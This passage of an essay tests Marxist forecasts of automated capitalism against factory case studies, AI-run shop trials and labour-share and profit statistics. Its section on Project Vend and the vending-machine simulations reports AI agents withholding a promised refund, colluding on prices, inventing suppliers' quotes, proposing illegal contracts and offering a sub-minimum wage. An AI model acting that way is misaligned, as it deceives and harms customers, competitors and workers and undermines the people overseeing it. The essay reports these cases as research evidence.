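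The link with Marx is looser here than in the other forecasts. Marx said in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it broke up old nations and hastened the social revolution. Land keeps the idea that capitalism destroys the old order, but not the idea that this leads to a social revolution. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he writes that capital revolutionises itself more thoroughly than any outside revolution could. He therefore dismisses left-wing attempts to separate technological progress from capitalism as artificial. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* traces his idea of capital as an alien intelligence to Immanuel Kant and to the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, but finds his interpretation of Deleuze and Guattari problematic.

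Land's evidence is that defenders of free markets and researchers on complex systems both describe order that arises without anyone planning it. He noted that Stuart Kauffman found such order when he generated almost random circuits, and that engineers who bolted simple robot parts together got behaviour nobody had designed. He thought these two ways of talking were converging because markets and machine intelligence were converging. On this view, capital is an intelligence that improves itself, and people are useful to it only for a time. d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, quotes Land's line from 1994, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

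Capital and AI do reinforce each other, since a company that sells a good model can buy more computers and train a better one. But even if capital and AI both develop without a planner, it doesn't follow that they will end up as the same thing. Coral reefs also form without a planner, and they aren't turning into markets. The companies that train the largest models don't fit that description very well either, since their managers decide what to train and how much to spend on it.

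If Land is making a factual claim, evidence against it would include state laboratories outside the market producing the most capable AI, or AI companies prospering for generations under firm human control. But The Dangerous Maybe concludes in *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence* that Land means something closer to "capitalism is capitalism", which no observation can support or refute.

Land's 1994 forecast refers to the near future, but he never said how near, so the fact that people still run companies more than thirty years later does not refute it. Lê's *Capitalism as Singularity* introduces an interview about why the technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence outruns human control, has already happened. If it has, the forecast is no longer about a future event that could fail to occur.

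Land is still discussing the subject, and in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)* he and Lê talk about how far he agrees with the free-market economists of the Austrian school and whether politics is a project for making AI friendly. d'Ancona reports that technology billionaires and far-right thinkers have taken up his vision. Their interest could influence what they build, but it doesn't make the forecast any more likely to have been right. The forecast also gives no one a reason to welcome the outcome, and someone who fully believed it could just as reasonably try to prevent it.

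### *Inhuman Power* and the machine proletarian

In *Inhuman Power*, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) took Land's scenario seriously but did not share his enthusiasm. According to Khreiche (2020, *Book Review*), they disagreed both with critics who say that AI is mostly hidden human labour, such as low-paid data cleaning, and with left-wing enthusiasts who expect automation to free people from capitalism.

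The book makes two forecasts. The more modest one builds on what Marx called the general conditions of production, the transport and communications that every business in a period relies on, such as railways and the telegraph. The book predicts that AI will join them as a "means of cognition" that firms buy as they buy electricity.

In DigiLabour's *Dyer-Witheford*, an interview from August 2019, Nick Dyer-Witheford said that companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft wanted to sell AI that other businesses could not do without. AI companies now routinely sell access to their models, so this forecast has been accurate so far. It would fail if most firms could manage without AI. If firms could run good models cheaply on their own machines, AI might still become a general condition of production, but the large suppliers would lose the power he expects them to have.

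He was more cautious about jobs. He thought AI might eventually cause a general crisis of employment, but as a "slow tsunami" mixed with ordinary booms and slumps. That is more realistic than Kurz's relentless climb, but much harder to check, because he described a slow crisis and gave no date by which it should arrive.

The more radical forecast concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could do any kind of work a person can. Kjøsen's machine proletarian would be an AGI that sells its own labour-power and has nothing else to sell.

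Suppose such a machine needs £60 a day for electricity and rented computers, and its work adds £100 to the value of its employer's product. The employer pays it £60 and keeps £40, just as with a human worker in Marx's account. If anyone can copy the machine, competition among the copies keeps the wage close to £60. A person who needs £80 a day to live on could not compete for the job. Employers would then still gain surplus value without human workers, and human beings would become "outdated hardware", a phrase Khreiche quotes from the book. According to the publisher's summary, people under capitalism will either become obsolete or turn into transhumans who work for wages until the end of the universe, and only a communist revolution can prevent both.

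Kjøsen's argument is more a demonstration that Marx's categories do not obviously exclude machines than a prediction. Kjøsen gives little explanation of why anyone would free an AGI, since a firm makes the same profit whether it owns the AGI or hires it. A firm that needed an AGI only occasionally would have a reason to free it, but the firm could also rent one from another owner, as companies already do with AI models. Machines would probably need a political campaign, or some power of their own, to gain the right to sell their labour. If AGIs remained property indefinitely, capitalism might still have no human workers, but it would not have the machine proletariat that Kjøsen describes.

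Khreiche praised the book's creative use of Marx but thought it treated the environment only briefly and made too little of science fiction in the chapter on AGI. The criticism about the environment also matters for the forecast, because the £60 in the example depends on electricity and on computers that someone has to build.

The three writers disagreed about what to do. In the interview, Dyer-Witheford said that some of his co-authors were interested in a communist form of transhumanism, while he leaned towards slower growth and less reliance on AI. James Steinhoff interviewed workers and managers in the AI industry for *Automation and Autonomy* (2021). He argued that skilled AI workers remain under capital's control and are helping to automate their own jobs. In a 2022 article, he examined synthetic data, which software generates for training AI. *Inhuman Power* had said that AI depended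 "for the moment" on data from large numbers of people, and synthetic data could weaken that dependence.

### Why Kurz and *Inhuman Power* reach opposite conclusions

Kurz and Dyer-Witheford and colleagues both start from Marx's idea of capital as an automatic subject, and both accept that surplus value comes from labour. Kurz concludes that capitalism cannot survive the loss of its human workers, while Dyer-Witheford and colleagues think it could continue with machines in their place. They disagree because Kurz assumes that only human beings can do the labour that creates value.

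Kurz describes abstract labour as the expenditure of human nerves, muscles and brain. If value consists of this, a machine cannot create any, however clever. *Inhuman Power* asks what is so special about human beings. Marx wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he builds the structure in his mind first. Khreiche reports that the book answers with research on animals and with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with play the book treats as creative.

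Marx gives some support to each side. His definition of value refers to human labour throughout, but Ross points out that Marx began his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* by denying that labour has a "supernatural creative power". If human labour has no such power, then a worker may be a source of surplus value because of their social position, which a machine could in principle occupy. Ross draws a different conclusion, because the machines he has in mind are commodities that someone owns.

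More evidence about what machines can do will not settle this, because Kurz's definition of value already excludes them.

Kurz's and Kjøsen's forecasts share a weakness on the question of whether owners would make money without human workers. Both assume that capitalism needs surplus value to survive. But the owners in Pack's economy of computers make a profit without any surplus value, so they would not need Kjøsen's machine proletarians to avoid the collapse Kurz predicts.

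## Case studies of automated factories and AI-run businesses

Pack's owners make their profit only on paper. Nobody has built an economy like theirs, but engineers have been automating individual factories since the nineteenth century, and AI systems have managed a few shops since 2025. A single case can show that machines can do a job, but not how far automation will spread or whether profit would survive if nobody worked. The most useful details in these cases are which tasks people still did and why.

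### The spinners who became minders

In the 1820s the cotton mills of Lancashire depended on mule spinners, skilled men who guided the yarn onto the spindles by hand and often went on strike. In 1825 the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts patented a self-acting mule, which wound the yarn by itself. Ten years later Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired factories, predicted that mills would dismiss most of the men and keep adolescents and children. He called the machine "a creation destined to restore order among the industrious classes". Marx quoted the line in *Capital* as evidence that employers used machines against strikers, and he too expected the machine to displace the skilled men.

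In *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979), the economic historian William Lazonick compared this forecast with what happened. In Lancashire the men stayed and became known as minders. A minder ran a pair of mules with one or two younger assistants, called piecers, who tied broken threads. He supervised the piecers and paid them out of his own piece-rate earnings. Lazonick argued that mill owners kept the minder because he managed the piecers for them. Later in the century the minders also had strong unions and agreed lists of piece rates, which made them harder to remove.

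The machine did not require this arrangement, since some mills in Glasgow, where employers had defeated the spinners' union in 1837, put women on the new mules. The historian Mary Freifeld later objected that Lazonick had underrated the minder's skill, because the self-acting mule still needed much adjustment by hand. Both explanations may be partly right, since employers could have valued minders both for their skill and for keeping order.

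Ure was right that a machine could take over the hardest part of the spinner's job, but he was wrong about what would happen to the spinner. The minders kept their jobs until ring frames, a different kind of spinning machine, replaced the mules in the twentieth century. Anyone who judged the minders' prospects in 1835 only by what the machine could do would have predicted their disappearance several generations too early.

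### Workshops with the lights off

A "lights-out" factory is one that can run in the dark because nobody needs to be on the shop floor. 武 and 洪 (2026), in *探访“黑灯工厂”*, describe one for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. At ten at night they found hardly anyone in a workshop of the Shenyang machine-tool company. Driverless carts brought workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, robot arms clamped them in place, and the line could run 24 hours a day. The company has converted three workshops this way.

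A section head said that one worker used to tend at most two machines, loading and unloading them by hand, and that the automated line had raised production efficiency by 50 per cent. If he meant output per worker, the company still needs about 67 people for work that used to take 100, but if he meant output per machine, the figure doesn't show how many workers the company needs.

武 and 洪 give no figures for employees or maintenance, so we can't tell from their account how much labour the workshop saves. The floor could be empty at ten at night and still have a busy day shift of fitters and programmers. One of the uses they list for AI in the factory is detecting people smoking, which suggests that people still come in.

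They also visited an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, where robots inspect the equipment and sweep the floor while two large mills grind the ore. The plant's operators are still the "watchmen and regulators" of Marx's 1858 notebook, but they work from a control room two kilometres away.

The Shenyang company uses machine tools to make machine tools, which makes it one of the closest real counterparts to the computers that make computers in Pack's economy. Pack's model, however, includes everything that goes into a new machine. A machine tool also needs steel, electronics and transport, and a visitor to one workshop cannot see how many people supply them.

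### People behind the software

AI systems depend on workers who may never meet the firms that use them. In *The Trainer, the Verifier, the Imitator* (2020), Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli and Marion Coville studied people who do small paid tasks on online platforms. Some prepare training data, for example by outlining the cars in a photograph. Others check a system's results, such as a voice assistant's transcript of a recording. A few do work that the customer believes software is doing.

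*Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had taken home less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT.

These tasks make a system dependent on labour to different degrees. Once people have labelled a set of photographs, a developer can use the labels in a system that runs a billion times, so each use involves very little labour, as with any software. With checking, someone may have to look at each new batch of results. When a person secretly does the job, it has not been automated.

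The study is good evidence that AI used human labour its customers did not see, but weaker evidence that it always will. Developers now also train models on synthetic data, and models can check some of each other's results. But developers have also begun to pay programmers, doctors and lawyers to write and grade harder examples. We would need statistics on the whole industry to tell whether the total amount of such work is rising or falling, and the study covers only a few platforms.

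### Claudius and the office fridge

In factories, machines mostly took over physical work. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, instead let an AI agent manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and left the physical work to people. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system.

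In the first phase the shop lost money. According to Anthropic, a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Staff had taken to ordering cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, as a joke, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it brought them back within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

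Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports better results in a second phase. The company switched to newer models, let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had much the same weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the checklists helped far more than the AI chief executive did.

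Some of the improvement came from the customers. Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* had not tired of it when Anthropic handed them the machine. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they talked Claudius into giving away its whole stock and bankrupted it.

People had to approve every purchase because Anthropic did not let Claudius make payments itself. They also delivered goods, stocked the shelves, and stepped in when the agents were about to do something illegal. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree in advance on a price for 400 pounds of onions for delivery in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

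Anthropic does not say whether its profit figures count these people's time, which would be a large part of an ordinary vending company's costs. The trial therefore shows that an AI agent could buy and sell at a margin in a friendly office, but it does not show that the business could pay for all the labour it used.

### Vending machines in simulation

A simulation can cover a year in a few hours and repeat the same year with different models. Andon Labs had built one before it stocked the fridge. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to run one machine, orders goods by email and sets the prices. A second AI agent stands in for the person who fills the machine.

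The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218 at the end of its runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. But its worst run ended at $476, below where it started. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, it assumed a delivery had arrived when it had not, failed to fill the machine, and announced that the business was closed. When a $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

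Later models rarely collapse like this. A harder version of the test lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017 in early 2026, more than twice what GPT-5.2 made. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn $63,000, which puts Claude's result at about 13 per cent of that level.

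The agents also became more ruthless. In the same test, Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then withheld it because "every dollar matters". In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* described a version in which three models ran rival machines on one street, could email each other, and began to fix prices. Claude Opus 5 won with an average of $11,182, which is not comparable with the earlier scores because the rules were different. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 price truces, invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers, and paid out $8.54 in refunds across six simulations. At one point it recognised that price-fixing might be illegal, but it later proposed it again.

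Marx thought that a capitalist personifies capital, whatever his character. Claudius filled that role badly, probably because its developer had trained it to be helpful. Opus 5 pursued profit more aggressively than most shopkeepers would. People chose the goal in both cases, so the simulations show that an AI agent can pursue profit hard when told to, but not that it would adopt that goal by itself.

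*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that compares AI agents with an ordinary program written to follow fixed rules from stock-control textbooks. It gave each of five models 40,000 yuan and 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with customer demand based on a real company's sales records. Stock had to pass through a shared warehouse, and each visit to fill a machine cost 35 yuan.

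| Manager | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Yuan gained per dollar of AI cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 1,117 |
| Fixed rules | 211 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 1,920 |

Every model made money in each of its three runs, which the models of early 2025 often did not. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules, and the others made mistakes that a careful clerk would avoid. DeepSeek's model once paid for a visit to add four items to a machine it had visited the day before. GLM's model ordered stock the warehouse did not have, corrected the order, and placed the same faulty order five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly towards the end than near the beginning, so there was little sign that the agents learned from experience.

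The result for the fixed rules suggests that much of a vending manager's job could have been automated long before language models. Based on the figures in the table, GPT-6.1 Sol cost roughly $240 for the half-year, less than 1 per cent of what it gained. However, Shi and colleagues ran only one simulated world, and they assumed rather than measured how customers respond to prices. Their simulation also still includes human labour, as a fee of 35 yuan for each visit to fill the machines. If nobody would do the work for that fee, the profits would disappear.

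### Luna and Mona

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. That month the company also opened a café in Stockholm under another agent, Mona, with a little over $21,000.

The agents handled much of the setup well. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona read the café's lease and listed urgent tasks, including the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two baristas. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona also arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

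Mona did worse at the daily routine. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish required. An Andon Labs employee blamed its limited memory, since old orders dropped out of the text it could take in at one time. Luna had a similar problem. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and somebody had to remind it.

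Neither business seems close to a profit. The café took in $5,700 in its first few weeks and spent more than $16,000. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* notes that much of the spending went on one-time costs, so the early loss was not alarming. But by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that on many days the AI alone cost at least as much as the café took in. When a newspaper visited the San Francisco shop in September, it found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot.

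Curiosity probably explains much of the café's early trade. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the $4,000 the café took in its first two weeks includes both deals, they made up almost a third of it. Cheaper AI would reduce Mona's costs, but the café would still need to attract customers and pay its baristas.

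Many cafés with human managers also fail, so without a similar human-run café for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the loss Mona caused.

A robot coffee shop in Beijing has the opposite division of labour. Zhang (2026), in *JD.com launches 24-hour unmanned coffee shop in Beijing*, describes machines that grind the beans, make the drink and put the cup in a cabinet for the customer. They made 202 cups in one hour, while the Stockholm café sold ten a day, though the first figure measures what machines can make and the second what people bought. The Beijing shop is called unmanned but still has staff, one of whom explained it to Zhang.

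At Luna's shop in San Francisco, human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Harry Braverman, who revived Marx's analysis of work in the 1970s, argued that managers keep the planning and leave workers to carry out the plans, as *Labor, Capital, and Machine* recounts. The shop divides work the same way, but software does the planning. In the Lancashire mills, by contrast, a machine took over the spinning and the spinner stayed on partly to supervise.

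Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes this as having no human "decision-makers", but that is true only of daily decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs legally employs the two full-time workers in San Francisco and guarantees their pay, because it does not want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgement alone. The company also provided the money and the lease, and it decides whether to keep covering the losses. An ordinary owner might have closed both businesses by now. Andon Labs can treat the losses as the cost of an experiment, so the survival of the shop and the café does not show that either could survive in the market.

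The company now has a commercial interest in the results too. 유 (2026), in *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집…"사업, AI에 맡겨보실래요?*, reports that in November the company opened a waiting list for owners who want its platform to run their businesses. Those owners would give up management but keep the business and its income, much as Marx's shareholders did. If the platform succeeds, there will be a large number of AI-run businesses whose owners need them to make money, which the trials so far lack.

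### Songs with few listeners

Recorded music is a better test of whether output can grow without consumers, because software can now make a song with almost no labour. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the French streaming service Deezer reported that it receives nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3 per cent of streams.

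The surge in AI-generated music is recent. Deezer (2025) reported receiving just over 50,000 AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, or 34 per cent of uploads. MusicRadar's *Deezer to launch an AI sniffer for users on all platforms* put the figure at 75,000 a day, or 44 per cent, by mid-2026. These figures imply that uploads of other tracks went from about 97,000 a day to 95,000, so AI-generated music has so far added to what people upload and hardly reduced it.

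Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and playlists, so few people come across them, and low streams do not prove that listeners dislike the songs. The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* reports that 97 per cent of people in a survey commissioned by Deezer could not tell AI music from human music, although 80 per cent wanted labels. A service that recommended AI songs like any others might find far more demand for them.

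Most streams of AI tracks may not come from human listeners. Deezer (2026) found that up to 85 per cent of streams on these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by bots that play songs to collect royalties. If that share still held, people listening to AI music would account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams on the service.

Even when software makes songs for other software to play, the money comes from people. Suppose subscribers pay £1 million into a royalty pool and play 100 million songs, so that each play earns 1p. If bots add 25 million undetected plays, each play earns 0.8p, and the fraudsters collect £200,000 that would have gone to the musicians people chose to hear. Deezer tries to prevent this by excluding fraudulent streams from its royalty payments.

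In Tugan-Baranovsky's circle of coal and iron, each firm pays the next for something it will use, whereas the bots pay at most for their own subscriptions. If the human subscribers left, there would be no royalties worth stealing, even if machines kept making songs.

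## Statistics on wages, profits and investment

If an economy were becoming independent of people, the change should appear in national statistics long before the last worker left. Labour's share of income should fall as machines take over the work, and investment should grow relative to consumption, as in Tugan-Baranovsky's example of coal and iron being used to produce more coal and iron. The theories disagree about the rate of profit. Marx expected it to fall, but in Steedman's model the owners earn more once the last workers have gone. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which has long records and much of the investment in AI.

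### Labour's share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, the sum of wages, profits, rents and all other income from production. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half.

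The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a different measure, which covers only businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working. On that measure, labour's share stayed near 63 per cent for much of the post-war period, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog. It then began a long decline. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the share at 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and 53.7 per cent in early 2026. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

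So the first prediction is right about the direction, but the fall has been slow. Labour's share fell by about 11 percentage points in 26 years, and at that rate it would take another 125 years to reach zero. There is no reason to expect a steady decline, but the calculation shows roughly how far the present economy is from the growth models in which labour's share approaches zero.

A smaller share need not mean lower pay. The economist Jared Bernstein, who writes online as econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives a simple rule:

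change in labour's share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

Suppose hourly pay rises by 4 per cent, prices by 3 per cent and output per hour by 2 per cent. Workers can buy 1 per cent more, but their share of output falls by about 1 per cent, from 52.8 to 52.3 per cent. Under the same rule, a burst of inflation can lower labour's share even without automation, and Bernstein thinks inflation caused by war was doing this in 2026.

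### What counts as pay

Statisticians can count a self-employed person's earnings as either wages or profits. The problem is bigger for doctors and consultants who own their firms. A dentist whose practice earns $200,000 can take it all as salary, or take $80,000 as salary and the rest as profit. Changes to US tax law since 1986 have encouraged owners to take more of their income as profit. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, found that this switch accounts for a third of the fall in labour's share of corporate income between 1978 and 2017. NBER's *Rise of Pass-Throughs Understates Labor’s Share of Income* (2022) puts the whole fall at about 5 percentage points, from 63 to 58 per cent, so relabelling accounts for a little under 2 points.

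National accountants used to treat a firm's spending on its own programmers as a running cost. They now treat the software those programmers write as an investment, which adds to the firm's output and belongs to its owners. For example, a firm might have sales of 100, pay 60 to its other staff and 20 to programmers, and buy nothing from other firms.

| | Software as a running cost | Software as an investment |
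|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Software made for the firm's own use | Not counted | 20 |
| Total output | 100 | 120 |
| Pay | 80 | 80 |
| Labour's share | 80% | 67% |

Counting spending on software, research and other intellectual property as investment does not change anyone's pay. Koh, Santaeulàlia‐Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, concluded that this accounting treatment explains the entire fall in the US labour share. Barkai, Nallareddy and Ogneva (2024) dispute this in their reply, *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline in the Labor Share*.

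The new accounts may describe ownership better than the old ones did, so I would not call the fall an illusion even if Koh and colleagues are right. Morris-Suzuki's spray painter put his knowledge into software that kept earning money for the firm without him, and an accountant who recorded only his wages would have missed that.

Labour's share of income also depends on whether income is measured before (gross) or after (net) subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Suppose an economy has a gross income of 100, of which 55 goes on pay and 15 on replacing equipment. If firms switch to chips that wear out faster, gross income and replacement costs might both rise by 5. Labour's share of gross income would then fall from 55 to 52 per cent, while its share of net income would stay at 65 per cent. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the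 World*, found that the two shares generally fell together in most countries over the four decades to 2014, so the choice of measure made little difference to the trend. It could make more difference in a country that is filling data centres with short-lived AI chips.

Outside the United States the evidence is mixed. Karabarbounis (2024), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, documents a continuing decline in other countries too. But Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019) quotes a study by Gilbert Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon, who corrected for self-employment, income from housing and the choice of start and end dates. They found no general decline in advanced economies and called the American fall after 2000 a puzzle. A law of capitalism should hold in more than one rich country, so their result counts against reading the American figures as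 the start of labour's disappearance from the economy.

### Rival explanations for the fall

Pay at a supermarket could fall from 60 to 50 per cent of the income the shop generates because the shop installed self-service tills, because it raised its prices after its only local rival closed, or because its staff lost a strike. The national accounts would record the same fall in each case.

Liberty Street Economics rules out a shift in output towards industries that employ few people as the cause of the falling payroll share. Between 2019 and 2024, the fall came entirely from changes within industries, as it had around the previous two recessions. The post finds little sign of anything new since the pandemic, although its industry figures stop before the steep fall of 2026. Automation would lower labour's share within industries, but so would weaker unions or less competition. Jacobin's *Profits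 Are Soaring. Workers' Share of Income Is Sinking* (2026) attributes the decline to decades of lost worker power, which is consistent with the totals.

AI cannot have started the decline, which was under way some twenty years before firms began to use language models. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve staff judge that AI's effects on the labour market so far are small and mixed. To find out how much automation has contributed to the decline, economists need to compare similar firms or industries that automated at different times.

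There is also some dispute about who has gained. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, points out that between early 2015 and early 2026 wages and salaries rose by 68 per cent, dividends and interest by only 52 per cent, and the profits that companies kept by 168 per cent. Long finds this reassuring, because companies can use retained profits for investment and research. It also fits Marx's account of the capitalist, whose role requires him to consume little of his profit and put the rest back into the business.

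Companies also pass retained profits to shareholders by buying back their own shares, and the national accounts do not count these payments as dividends. In its latest quarter, the chipmaker Nvidia earned $2.70 a share. Its quarterly dividend is 25 cents a share, but it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks together, about 43 per cent of its profit.

### The rate of profit

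A larger share of income for profit does not guarantee a higher rate of profit, which also depends on how much capital firms need:

rate of profit = profit's share of output × (output ÷ capital)

If output is 100, profit 40 and capital 200, the rate of profit is 20 per cent. If profit rises to 47 but firms need capital of 300 to produce the same output, the rate falls to about 16 per cent. Labour's share of output can therefore fall while the rate of profit also falls, as Marx's law predicts.

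Economists who estimate the rate of profit disagree mostly about how to value old equipment. Suppose a mill bought a machine for £100, the price of such machines has since doubled, and the machine brings in £20 a year. The mill earns 20 per cent on what it paid (the historical cost) but only 10 per cent on what a replacement would cost now (the current cost). Inflation opens a gap between the two rates, and the gap closes when inflation subsides. Inflation was high in the 1970s and fell after 1980, the same period in which the estimates diverge.

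Gérard Duménil and Dominique Lévy, in *Capital Resurgent* (2004), valued capital at current cost and found that profitability in the United States and Europe fell from the 1960s to the early 1980s and then recovered. Andrew Kliman, in *The Failure of Capitalist Production* (2012), used historical cost for US corporations and found no lasting recovery. Kliman belongs to the temporal school, which measures profit against the money investors actually advanced. That is sensible for judging past investments, but a firm deciding whether to build a mill today has to pay today's prices. Marx also valued machines by what it would take to reproduce them now, which favours current cost.

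The results also depend on which countries and sectors are studied. Deepankar Basu, Julio Huato and colleagues combined data from many countries in *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019* (2022) and found that the profit rate fell strongly up to 1980 and more weakly afterwards. They attributed the decline to falling output per unit of capital, which is close to the mechanism Marx described. Paul Gomme, B. Ravikumar and Peter Rupert, who are not Marxists, studied only the United States in *Secular Stagnation and Returns on Capital* (2015) and found that the return on capital had not fallen with interest rates.

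Liberty Street Economics' *The R*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026) notes that labour's share of income and the natural rate of interest, roughly the rate that keeps an economy steady, have both fallen over the past quarter-century. Someone looking for Marx's law of the falling rate of profit could easily mistake the lower interest rate for lower profitability, which is a reason not to use interest rates as a substitute for profit rates.

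The rate of profit fell from the 1960s to the early 1980s under both ways of valuing capital. Whether it kept falling after that depends on the valuation method and the countries included, so Marx's law of a falling rate of profit is not well established. The figures also don't support Mandel's and Kurz's expectation that profits would shrink as fewer workers were needed, since American profits have recently grown faster than wages.

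### The AI build-out

Investment in AI is the best current test of Tugan-Baranovsky's idea, because so much of it is companies buying equipment from one another. Furman estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) that the US spends about $840 billion a year, or 2½ per cent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. That is already more than in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Van Nieuwerburgh projects in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that spending will average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would exceed the railway boom too.

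The effect on GDP has been much smaller. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of that, and imports don't add to domestic output. Furman uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the build-out raised GDP by only 0.3 per cent. Including the boom in share prices roughly doubles his estimate, to 0.6 per cent, partly because people spend more when their shares rise.

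So far, data centres seem to have grown more at the expense of other investment than of consumption. Private investment apart from data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Spending on building factories fell by 22 per cent in a year. Furman expects higher interest rates to hold back some of this other investment, though factory building could also have slowed for reasons unrelated to AI. Because this 0.7-point fall offset part of the 1.3-point rise in investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment, total private investment rose by only about 0.6 percentage points of GDP.

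Over a longer period, consumption's share of US GDP has risen, contrary to Tugan-Baranovsky's prediction, from about 60 per cent in the 1960s to about 68 per cent in the mid-2020s. Part of the increase is medical care, which the accounts treat as household consumption even when the government pays for it. Labour's share of income fell during the later part of this period, but consumption's share of spending did not, because people also live on pensions, benefits, property income and borrowing.

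China is closer to the economy Tugan-Baranovsky imagined, with household consumption at only about 40 per cent of GDP. But consumption's share was already that low long before the AI boom, and many Chinese factories sell to consumers abroad.

### Who the chips are for

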